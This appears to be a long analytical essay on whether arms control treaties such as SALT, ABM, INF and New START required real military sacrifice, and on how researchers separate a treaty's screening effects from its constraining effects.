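SALT I and its successor, SALT II, dealt with weapons that both superpowers wanted. The talks produced mostly limits rather than bans, but they show that the two sides were selective about what they limited even within a single negotiation. In May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that each country could fire at the other.

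Downs and colleagues point out that the United States had no such launchers under construction, and that the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. Both sides could also add missiles on submarines, and they remained largely free to improve their existing missiles. One important improvement was to put several warheads on a missile, each able to hit a different target. A country with 1,000 launchers and one warhead on each missile could switch to three-warhead missiles and have 3,000 warheads without building a new launcher.

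SALT II, signed in 1979, was somewhat more demanding because it required significant cuts in the number of launchers or bombers in service. But it let the number of ICBMs with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. Downs and colleagues calculate that the total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles each bomber could carry, could rise by 50 to 70 percent. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and both sides' projected programmes.

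In a paper for the American National Defense University, Howard De Wolf found that earlier agreements placed modest limits on nuclear forces and generally did not reduce them much. He made an exception for the treaty on missile defences.

The limits may have fitted the plans so well for at least two other reasons. After almost a decade of talks, military planners may already have fitted their programmes to the limits they expected, in which case Goldblat's comparison makes SALT II look shallower than it was. The negotiators may also have limited launchers because they could verify the number. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The negotiators would perhaps have chosen the same limit even if both armies had badly wanted more launchers.

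How much the 1972 Interim Agreement's freeze restricted each side also depends on the baseline. It required almost no change from what each side had or was already building, but it may have held the Soviet Union below its trend, since a country that was still building launchers might well have started more. Downs and colleagues compare the agreement only with the status quo.

SALT II also shows that shallow limits don't guarantee success. The United States never ratified the treaty. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia entry, gives two reasons: the treaty preserved some Soviet advantages in heavy missiles, and the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan. Americans could accept a large increase in both sides' total weapons and still object to how the treaty divided them.

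### What makes a weapon easy to ban

A few treaties from one rivalry are a small sample, but the legal scholars Watts and Crootof looked for patterns in a longer history of attempts to control weapons. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise his work, Watts lists six properties that affect whether states can regulate a weapon. Weapons are hard to regulate if they are effective or if armed forces have already deployed them widely. It is also hard to ban a weapon if military doctors can treat the wounds it causes in the usual way, which may help explain why glass fragments were easy to ban. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that could upset the balance of power, but they rarely succeed. Notoriety can help a campaign for regulation, while novelty has sometimes helped and sometimes hindered it.

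Crootof considers only bans, and her eight factors include features of both the treaty and the weapon. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, if the prohibition is narrow and clear, and if an earlier rule already covers the weapon. It is less likely to succeed if the weapon has proved useful or is the only way to achieve some military goal. Public campaigns may have some influence, though Crootof calls this factor "far from decisive". It also matters how many states join and which ones, because a ban can hardly count as successful if the states that make the weapon stay out.

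Scharre and Lamberth reduce these lists to two questions: whether states want a ban, and whether they could keep it. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which for Scharre and Lamberth includes its danger to stability and to civilians as well as the injuries it causes. Their ability to keep a ban depends on whether the line is clear, whether armies can obey the rule in practice, whether rivals can observe each other, and how many states have to cooperate. Scharre and Lamberth give military value the most weight in whether states want a ban, but no direct role in whether they could keep it.

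Some of Scharre and Lamberth's cases are hard to explain by usefulness alone. Police forces regularly use expanding bullets, but many states have renounced them in war because of an 1899 declaration. Riot-control gas is legal against rioters but illegal against enemy soldiers. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found carrying one. No treaty banned the bayonet, and Germany presumably saw some use in one that could cut wood, but the reprisals made it a liability. Scharre and Lamberth also find that whether a rule is legally binding has little or no effect on whether it works.

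Scharre and Lamberth write that bans on taking war into new places have succeeded only when the weapons had little value there *and* the line was clear. Antarctica met both conditions, since bases there had little military value and a continent is about as clear a boundary as a treaty can set. The early attempts to limit bombing from the air, which failed, involved a more valuable weapon, but they also had complicated rules about which targets were legal. Because these cases differ in both respects, the low value of Antarctic bases may not fully explain why that ban succeeded.

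New weapons are also easier to ban because, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, no army depends on a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and there may be no officials whose careers are tied to it. This would help explain why keeping weapons out of a place is easier than removing them. An early ban might therefore succeed even if the weapon would later have been valuable.

### Bans that nobody has tested

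Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as finding no reported departure from the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties in four decades. The Seabed Treaty's parties reviewed it in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and by 1992 the Conference on Disarmament thought further meetings unnecessary, according to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. This record is consistent both with a sceptic's view that the treaty banned something nobody planned to do and with Nixon's view that it could stop an arms race before it started.

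Even forty years of compliance with the Seabed Treaty do not show whether it is effective. The seabed would be free of nuclear weapons if the treaty prevented states from putting them there, but also if no state wanted to. An observer who at first thought these two explanations equally likely would still have no reason to favor either. Downs and colleagues mention a further possibility, that each superpower expected the other to retaliate in kind if it broke the agreement dramatically. In that case, mutual fear might have kept the seabed free of weapons even without a treaty.

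Plans from before the negotiations would help show whether a ban stopped a state from doing something it wanted to do. So would the coastal strip that the Seabed Treaty leaves out, where a state may still place nuclear weapons off its own shores. If a superpower had armed its strip but left the rest of the seabed empty, the treaty would look effective. If it had left the strip empty too, it probably didn't want seabed weapons much, though it might have wanted only missiles hidden in mid-ocean, which are not quite the same weapon as missiles near the coast.

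## Did rivals ever give up weapons they valued?

The Antarctic and Seabed treaties covered places where, as far as anyone has shown, neither superpower planned a major weapons system. Other agreements covered battleships, missile defences and nuclear missiles, which governments had already built or were paying to develop. If rivals gave up any of these while still preparing for a possible war with each other, then they sometimes accept bans that require a military sacrifice.

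Sceptics of arms control say that states ban only weapons they don't want, and also that hostile states cheat. These complaints partly conflict. A government rarely builds a forbidden ship in secret unless it wants the ship, so cheating is evidence that the ban covered something of military value. Both complaints can still be true under Gray's thesis that arms control is either impossible or unimportant, because hostile states might break every treaty that bans weapons they want and keep only the others. A good counterexample is therefore a weapon that a state valued and then went without for a long time.

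### Battleships and island bases

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as giving each side a different advantage. The treaty allowed Japan six tons of battleships for every ten it allowed the United States, but the United States also agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Its larger fleet would have had to cross an ocean to fight near Japan and would have had no strong bases there.

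Unlike the limit on tonnage, the promise about bases was an outright prohibition. In *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), a paper for the research institute CSBA, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman writes that the promise caused severe operational problems for the US Navy. He adds that the United States never built its fleet up to the size the treaty allowed, partly because the negotiations encouraged restraint. A government that did not pay for permitted ships might not have paid for fortresses either, so the promise may have hurt the navy less than it appeared to.

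The treaty concentrated on battleships, the most destructive naval weapons of the time. According to Edelman, it left out smaller warships and did not account for submarines and air power. Competition moved into those areas. The system slowed the naval race in the 1920s but collapsed in the 1930s under German and Japanese rearmament. Edelman agrees with the historian Robert Kaufman that arms limits fail without a matching improvement in political relations, a view close to Gray's.

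Japan's secret violations show that it wanted more than the treaty allowed. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, describes similar cheating by Germany, whose navy was limited first by the Treaty of Versailles and then by a naval agreement with Britain. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700, 19 percent more. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was officially 10,000 tons but displaced 14,475. A senior British naval planner who had helped negotiate the agreement with Germany said that the main safeguard against such cheating was the signatories' good faith. The British began to realise how far they had deceived themselves only after they sank the *Bismarck* and questioned the survivors.

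Germany and Japan accepted limits on weapons they valued but did not really give them up. The American promise about bases is better evidence against the claim that rivals agree only to prohibitions that don't weaken them militarily, because the United States put itself at a disadvantage near Japan and kept its word.

### From twelve missile defence sites to two

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming missiles. Many strategists thought such systems dangerous. Each superpower deterred the other by its ability to retaliate, and a government might be tempted to strike first if it expected its defences to stop the missiles the other side had left. President Lyndon Johnson also worried about the expense. In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, he warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, of "colossal costs" to both countries that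 would make neither people much safer.

When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, his Defense Department did not accept the argument summarized in Perkovich's quotation. According to Maurer, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computers would produce a far better anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system than the Soviet Union could build. Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites across the country, which many defence officials saw as a first step towards something more capable. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, wanted to ban ABM systems as soon as possible.

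In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. By autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites in the near future. They began to favour a strict treaty because it would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. American negotiators proposed very low limits in April 1970, and the Soviets immediately accepted them in principle.

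That summer, however, Senate debates suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended missile fields in the Midwest, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. The delegations argued about this for most of a year, and the Americans came down to two for one. By then the department had a new plan, under which the United States would place thousands of short-range interceptors next to its missile silos and the Soviet Union would keep only its one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger thought that the Soviets would accept only equality. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, which the two governments later reduced to one.

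How much the United States gave up under the treaty depends on the baseline. It gave up ten sites compared with the Pentagon's original plan, two compared with the four that Laird and Packard later expected Congress to fund, and none compared with the two that Congress had already authorised. Opposition in Congress therefore explains most of the apparent sacrifice. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the Defense Department would hardly have fought so long for better terms if it thought it had nothing to lose.

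It is less clear what the Soviet Union gave up. Laird and Packard supported a treaty because they feared that the Soviets would otherwise deploy many more interceptors than Congress would fund for the United States. If they were right, Moscow gave up a real opportunity. But Maurer describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed, and the Soviets may have accepted so quickly because they mainly wanted to stop the American system.

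### Bargaining for advantage

Maurer's main point is that American officials supported the ABM Treaty for different reasons. Smith and Rogers wanted to stop a weapon they considered dangerous. Laird and Packard wanted to hold the Soviets back while American technology improved. Kissinger wanted some of both, and told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve equality at worst and an American edge at best.

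The officials who sought an advantage won several concessions. The United States could still build and test a small system, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. It could also research more exotic technologies, but not test them. Dodge writes that the treaty prohibited American missile defence research, but Maurer's more detailed account contradicts this. Either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith's side and the Soviet negotiators thought this clause unnecessary, but Nixon's security staff and the Defense Department insisted on it in case the United States later wanted to leave.

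A treaty can require a military sacrifice even when both sides sign it to gain an advantage, because if a ban gives one rival a military advantage, the other must lose something. Maurer lists several ways this can happen. A government may fall for a trick, or a weak leader may accept poor terms because the agreement is popular at home. The two sides may each gain in a different area, as in 1922, or they may disagree about how a weapon will develop, so that each expects to gain the advantage. In all these cases at least one state gives up something useful, though it may not realise this when it signs. The search for advantage therefore explains why governments agree to such sacrifices.

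Armed forces may also be compensated by their own government for giving up a weapon. Perkovich writes that American presidents need military leaders to endorse a treaty, and usually have to fund other weapons to get that endorsement. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, complained that the government was using the arms talks to "sandbag" Congress into heavy additional spending on weapons. Armed forces can therefore lose a weapon they value and still be satisfied with the overall bargain. Perkovich concludes that governments rarely negotiate actual nuclear disarmament.

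The limits on missile defence held the United States back more as the technology improved. The Reagan administration tested how far it could stretch them for its Strategic Defense Initiative, but according to Maurer the new technologies weren't mature enough to deploy. By the late 1990s many American officials and experts thought they were, and wanted protection against countries such as North Korea. The Clinton administration asked Russia to relax the treaty, and Russia refused. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. So for at least a few years the treaty kept the United States from building something it wanted, but the United States withdrew soon after the limits began to hold it back.

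### Missiles already in service

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned weapons that both superpowers had already deployed, so opponents in Congress had not stopped those weapons. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) describes the treaty as a ban on all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional.

In November 1981 the United States proposed eliminating these missiles altogether. Perkovich reports that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded President Reagan to make the proposal, partly because an administration that wanted money for new weapons had to look interested in arms control. Six years later the Soviet government under Mikhail Gorbachev surprised observers by agreeing.

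The Soviet Union gave up its own missiles, and in return the United States gave up missiles in Europe that the Soviet Union saw as a threat. Both armed forces also gave up less than the phrase "an entire class of missiles" suggests, because the treaty covered only land-based ones. Russia could legally deploy its Kalibr cruise missile at sea, for instance, but not on land.

Both countries later had uses for the missiles the treaty banned. Edelman recounts that Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested strongly about the treaty to his American counterpart in 2005. Two years later he told the next American defence secretary that Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. China gave the United States a similar reason to want them. In 2020, a year after the treaty ended, the Pentagon reported that China had more than 1,250 ground-launched missiles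 in this range, while the longest-range conventional ballistic missile that American forces could launch from the ground reached 300 kilometres. This is weaker evidence about 1987, before China had built most of its arsenal. But both superpowers had paid to develop and deploy their missiles before the treaty, which suggests that they thought them useful then too.

According to Edelman, START, the 1991 treaty on longer-range nuclear weapons, greatly reduced the American and Soviet arsenals. After the Cold War, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. Perkovich writes that stockpiles peaked at about 31,000 warheads for the United States and 40,000 for the Soviet Union, compared with roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each when he wrote.

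Some of these reductions were smaller than they looked. Edelman points out that New START counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried, so 50 bombers that could each carry 10 warheads counted as 50 warheads instead of 500. He thinks the rule allowed both sides to increase their real numbers. The long fall in stockpiles also includes weapons that no treaty covered, since the two governments withdrew many shorter-range nuclear weapons in parallel without a formal agreement.

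The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited non-nuclear forces, dates from the same period. Russia "suspended" its participation in 2007, although the treaty made no provision for suspension. Edelman thinks some Russian complaints about the treaty had a basis, but writes that Moscow seemed more interested in being aggrieved than in settling them. A state may leave a treaty partly in protest, so withdrawal is less reliable evidence than secret cheating that the state badly wanted the forces the treaty forbade.

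### Did equal limits cancel the cost?

The nuclear treaties set equal limits for the two sides, but equal restraint still reduces what each side can do militarily, even if the balance between them stays the same. Equal limits can also require very unequal cuts. If one country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 1,500, a common limit of 800 makes the first give up 200 and the second 700.

Equal numbers did not always mean an equal military loss. Laird and Packard wanted four American ABM sites for each Soviet one because they thought the United States had better technology and would give up that advantage by accepting equal numbers.

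The argument about balance overlooks the countries that hadn't signed the INF Treaty. Even if the cuts had not changed the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, they would have weakened both relative to those countries. In 2007 Russia tried, with American support, to extend the treaty to other countries, but none would join. Ivanov's complaint makes sense only if the missiles would have been useful to Russia even though the United States had given up its own.

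### A changing Soviet Union

The objection that a changing Soviet Union might have cut its weapons anyway is harder to answer. Edelman writes that the INF Treaty and START became possible largely because changes inside the Soviet Union had made the struggle for control of Europe less important. The American and Soviet governments also withdrew short-range nuclear weapons in parallel without a treaty, which supports the objection.

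The objection is weaker for the INF Treaty than for the later START and CFE treaties, because three months before the INF Treaty was signed, the American government still saw the Soviet Union as a rival that might cheat. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) describes a meeting on 10 September 1987 at which President Reagan's advisers presented the unresolved issues in the INF talks. The most important was how strictly to verify the treaty, and the advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Two years earlier, the American government had accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty, and the Soviets had not yet admitted the violation.

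This does not show what Moscow would have done without a treaty. Gorbachev could have scrapped the missiles without waiting for the Americans. He held out for American cuts instead, which suggests that the missiles were worth something to him, though perhaps only as bargaining chips.

Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped produce the agreement. She argues in her book that arms control becomes more likely when political volatility makes a government less sure what its rival will do. She defines volatility as significant changes in a country's political conditions, such as a new leader or social unrest, that might alter its foreign policy.

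Suppose a state gains 10 from mutual restraint, compared with continuing to compete, if its rival keeps its word. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspections but only 4 with them, because it finds out sooner. Inspections also reveal some of the state's own secrets, which lowers its payoff by 2.

| Chance that the rival will keep its word | Expected value of restraint without inspections | Expected value of restraint with inspections |
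|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −4.6 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 |
| 90% | 7 | 6.6 |

A state that is almost sure its rival will cheat does best to go on competing. If it is almost sure the rival will comply, it can rely on informal restraint and avoid the burden of inspections. An agreement with strict inspections is its best choice only when it is less sure either way. Vaynman calls the move from distrust to such an agreement "risking", and the INF Treaty fits this pattern. In "hedging", states that used to trust each other become less certain and write down their informal understanding, usually with light monitoring such as an exchange of reports.

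In the shift Vaynman describes, a government that goes from seeing a 10 percent chance that its rival will comply to seeing a chance closer to 50 percent may still think cheating more likely than not. If she is right, rivals can agree to give up valuable weapons before their relations have really improved, which Gray's thesis would not predict. But in her theory, as in Gray's, the timing of agreements depends more on politics than on weapons.

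Her evidence has limits here. She has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, but they include demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, so the total doesn't show how often rivals gave up anything valuable. She assumes that restraint can benefit both sides and asks when they manage to agree, explicitly leaving aside the older dispute about whether arms control has benefits at all. For the Soviet side of the INF talks, she has memos in which Gorbachev's advisers discussed Reagan's political troubles, but she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

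In their earlier article, Egel and Vaynman argue that states have signed agreements in both tense and relaxed periods. They count SALT I and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 as products of better relations, and the INF Treaty as the main example of an agreement negotiated amid tension. Edelman uses the INF Treaty to show that agreement follows political change. Each account fits part of the history, because Reagan made his proposal during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, but the Soviets accepted it only under a new leader. This shows that waiting for good relations before starting talks would have been a mistake, but it is weak evidence that rivals can complete an agreement to give up weapons they value while relations stay bad.

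### Violations and withdrawals

Dodge draws a much harsher lesson from these treaties. She argues that democracies keep their agreements while authoritarian states ignore the parts that become inconvenient, so arms control mostly restrains the United States. She quotes Gray's argument that arms control must fail because of the same hostility that makes states need it. In the foreword, Keith Payne, a co-founder of her institute, recalls Gray joking that arms control arrives soon after peace does.

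Dodge also explains why detecting a violation often achieves little. Leaders who have promoted a treaty don't want to tell voters that it has failed, and accusing the other side may oblige them to spend more on defence. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty prohibited. The Reagan administration formally called it a violation in 1985, two years after its discovery, and the Soviets admitted this only in 1989. Dodge attributes the admission to political change in Moscow rather than American pressure.

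The INF Treaty lasted longer before its most serious violation. According to Edelman, Russia decided around 2008 to develop missiles in the forbidden range. The State Department publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Dodge reports that Russia then expanded the forbidden activity while the United States continued to observe the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2019. Dodge concludes that arms control as Washington has usually practised it leaves the country less secure than no arms control would.

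Russia has tended to cheat on treaties and the United States to withdraw from them, but Moscow has not always cheated. Perkovich points out that the Soviet Union corrected the Krasnoyarsk violation, and that Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States left it. Withdrawal is legal and open, so a rival at least has warning, but the agreement still ends when one party no longer finds it useful.

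Egel and Vaynman argue that cheating doesn't always make an agreement worthless or prevent new ones. The superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty and START while the Krasnoyarsk dispute was still unresolved. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military forces, gave the United States useful information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, even though Washington had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010.

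If Edelman's date is right, about two decades passed between the signing of the INF Treaty and Russia's decision to develop new missiles of the kind it banned. A state that scraps missiles and goes without them for that long has given them up in any ordinary sense, even if it later changes its mind. Those years are somewhat less convincing as evidence because Russia was poor in the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, and might not have built many new missiles anyway. Even so, the INF Treaty is the best counterexample to the strong claim, because even while Washington still feared Soviet cheating, both governments destroyed missiles that were in service.

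New START is another treaty that worked for a while, so it is similarly unclear how to value it. It entered into force in 2011, and Perkovich writes that the two sides completed the required reductions in 2018. They extended it by five years in early 2021. Russia later refused inspections, and President Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Dodge is particularly critical of two former American negotiators who wrote after the suspension that it did not jeopardise the supreme interests of the United States. She replies that if treaties are important, so are violations and suspensions. She has a point, because a treaty whose collapse would change nothing could hardly have achieved much. But a treaty can matter without being a supreme interest, which is the very high standard these agreements set for withdrawal. The State Department finding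 she cites concerned the refusal of inspections, and an American official said in February 2023 that there was no evidence of other violations. Dodge answers that such evidence is hard to find without inspections, so Russia's compliance in the treaty's last three years is much less certain than the reductions of 2018.

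## How can one tell whether a treaty changed anything?

The INF Treaty was a military sacrifice for Moscow only if Moscow would otherwise have kept its missiles, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the treaty. Political scientists who study agreements with many members face the same problem, and some have tried to solve it by comparing states that joined with similar states that did not.

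Counting violations is not enough to show whether a treaty changed what states did. Suppose 60 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and the other 40 want it. If only the 60 sign a ban, every signatory complies and the other 40 arm, just as they would have without the ban. Now suppose all 100 sign, and 10 of the 40 go without the weapon because they signed, while the other 30 acquire it. The ban has changed what ten states did, even though compliance is only 70 percent.

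A treaty *screens* if the states that join would have complied anyway, and *constrains* if joining changes what a state does. Downs and colleagues suspected that much of the good record of compliance came from screening, and there is some direct evidence that officials avoid promises they may not keep. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor presented a hypothetical trade agreement to 95 experienced Americans from government, business and interest groups, including former members of Congress. They varied whether the United States had a 50 percent chance of later breaking the agreement and, separately, whether the agreement included formal penalties. Respondents were less willing to join when a violation was likely, even without penalties.

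Governments sometimes join treaties they don't obey. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that Russia has joined 11 of 18 global human rights treaties and overtly violates them. But in at least one part of arms control, states do seem more likely to stay out of treaties that would constrain them. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states that could join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and found that those with more reason or ability to build nuclear weapons, such as states involved in military conflicts or with nuclear-related resources, were less likely to ratify.

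### An argument about currency controls

The best-known attempt to separate screening from constraining concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

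Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and nonsignatories in 76 percent. But much of the change came before governments signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing, because the IMF usually encouraged members to remove their restrictions before urging them to sign. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug.

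Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as economic growth, but not directly for a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore used three linked equations, one to predict which states sign and two to predict restrictions separately for signatories and nonsignatories. If states that were more likely to sign than predicted were also less likely to impose restrictions than predicted, something unmeasured probably influenced both. Among signatories, the correlation between these deviations was −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, as one would expect from screening.

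She then predicted how the average nonsignatory would have behaved if it had signed, with everything else held constant. In the first year after a state lifted its restrictions, signing made the state 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back. After that the effect almost disappeared. She concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the standard method had attributed to the treaty.

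Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), arguing that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government may sign because it expects to comply, then face a crisis in which it keeps the rule only because it has staked its reputation on doing so.

They also found a technical fault in the selection model, which includes a marker for the years after a state signed. Only signatories have such years, so the marker perfectly predicts who signed. As a result, the model's estimates would not converge on the right values even with unlimited data.

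Simmons and Hopkins's most damaging objection may be that von Stein had changed several things at once. When they reran her model without the correction for selection, the estimated effect one year after a state's last restriction was 16.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 with the correction. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the drop from Simmons's original estimate of 27 points. Most of the rest came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a state last had restrictions.

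Simmons and Hopkins preferred *matching*, which pairs each signatory with a nonsignatory that was almost the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a state signed in the fifth year. They looked for matches among 1,634 periods without a signature, seeking the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated probability of signing. To capture political will, they also compared how open the countries were to foreign capital, how democratic they were and whether they belonged to the main trade treaty. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

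That interval is wide, and about a third of the signatories had no suitable match. Among those that did, in a typical version of the matched data, the share with restrictions had fallen only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent in the four years before signing. The countries that reformed before signing, which best fit von Stein's account, seem to have largely dropped out of the comparison, so both sides may be partly right about different countries.

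Simmons and Hopkins still disagree with von Stein about whether anyone can measure political will. Matching assumes that no unmeasured influence affects both signing and compliance, while the selection model allows for one but depends heavily on assumptions about its statistical form. They also disagree about how to count changes made before signing. Simmons and Hopkins think a government that plans to sign has good reason to comply early, so some of the earlier reform may be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein doubts this because states behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, which is not what one would expect of states trying to build a reputation. The same question arises in arms control if a general staff shelves a weapon because talks have begun. In a later review of research on treaty compliance, Simmons called the available methods, including those in both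 2005 articles, "highly imperfect".

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

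It describes a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the most advanced of these. They matched members in particular years with nonmembers that had seemed about equally likely to ratify and were similar in other measured ways. They estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for a nonmember and 1.14 percent for a member.

This is fairly strong evidence that the treaty constrains, since any unmeasured influence would have to be large to reverse the result. But the most important factor to measure, how much a government wants the bomb, is also the one it has most reason to hide. CSIS describes one type of state that never wanted nuclear weapons and another that wanted them but joined under pressure from allies. A third type joined willingly, but later leaders regretted this and found it hard to leave because expelling the inspectors would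 have revealed their plans. All three types look alike in the data. The third shows how a treaty that only screened states at first can constrain them later.

The estimate also reflects more than the effect of a promise, because NPT members accept inspections and other governments have been willing to use sanctions or force against violators. Even if the treaty caused the whole difference between members and nonmembers, a ban without inspections or threats might achieve much less.

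### What armies do in wartime

Treaties on the conduct of war are useful to researchers because wars give armies strong reasons to break them. The political scientist James Morrow collected data on all wars between states from 1899 to 1991. According to the legal scholar Chilton, who reviewed Morrow's book, the data record how far each state in a pair of enemies complied with the rules in nine areas, such as the treatment of prisoners.

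In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow finds that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. He interprets a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply, which is compatible with screening. He also finds that states responded more strongly to each other's conduct when both had ratified. Screening alone explains this less well, because a state that would have complied anyway should be less influenced by its enemy's conduct. However, pairs of states that both ratify may differ from other pairs in ways the data don't capture.

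Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, gives a reason a treaty might matter even though nobody can enforce it during a war. Two armies may each be willing to spare prisoners as long as the other does, but they need to know what the other side considers a violation, and a public treaty can settle that. In such cases a state complies out of self-interest, as a sceptic would expect, but it might not have done so without the treaty. When the two sides understand the law differently, prisoners can be killed. A Japanese law of 1942 treated air raids on Japan as violations of international law, punishable by death, and in August 1945 Japanese officers beheaded seventeen captured American airmen under it.

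Morrow writes that states have mostly kept the treaties on chemical weapons, that limits on targeting civilians have generally failed, and that the rules on prisoners have a mixed record. In his statistical work, compliance is lower where individual soldiers have more opportunity to commit violations, which is a different explanation from military value. A soldier can kill a prisoner against orders, for example, but can hardly launch a gas attack alone.

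### A review of 224 studies

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues combined research from many fields. As one of them explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 suitable studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for a statistical synthesis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that enforcement mechanisms could improve treaties in other fields. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that demanding agreements need punishment for violations.

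This gives sceptics some support, but a synthesis shares the problems of the studies it combines. Treaties seemed to work in finance, for example, but von Stein disagreed with Simmons and Hopkins about a single treaty article even with thirty years of data. Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are. If the states most worried about war are the most eager for arms control, signatories may fight more than nonsignatories even if the treaties help them. This is a realistic concern because Fuhrmann and Li find that states expecting conflict with nuclear powers were more likely to ratify nuclear-weapon-free zones.

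### When there are only two rivals

A ban between two rivals gives researchers far less to compare. To estimate the INF Treaty's effect, they would want several countries that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union but had not signed. China was outside the treaty and built many missiles in the forbidden range, which makes it more likely that the United States would have built some without the treaty. But China had different enemies, and the United States could launch similar missiles from ships and aircraft instead. More years of data would not help much, because twenty years of records on two states give forty yearly observations of the same treaty.

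Matching also requires that one state's signature not change the behaviour of the state it is compared with, but rivals respond to each other. China may have found its missiles more useful because the Americans had none of their own on land, in which case the treaty influenced China's behaviour too.

CSIS notes that when there are few cases, small changes in how researchers classify or date secret programmes can alter statistical results. No statistical method can find a treaty's effect on a weapon that nobody ever built, such as a nuclear missile on the seabed.

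Historical records can partly replace the missing comparisons. Von Stein advises researchers who study individual cases to examine a state's behaviour long before it signed as well as afterwards, and to ask why it signed. In arms control, that means reading internal records from before and during the talks, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* does for the ABM Treaty.

A cancelled programme is good evidence that a treaty changed something if the programme had money and working prototypes, and if officials ended it because of the treaty. The evidence is much weaker if the tests had already failed. Even a memorandum in which officials blame the treaty needs careful reading, because they may prefer that explanation to admitting a technical failure, or may want compensation for their department.

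If a treaty ends and a government quickly revives a programme it had dropped when it signed, the treaty was probably holding it back. A long delay suggests that the government had lost interest, though it may also have lost the engineers and factories it would need.

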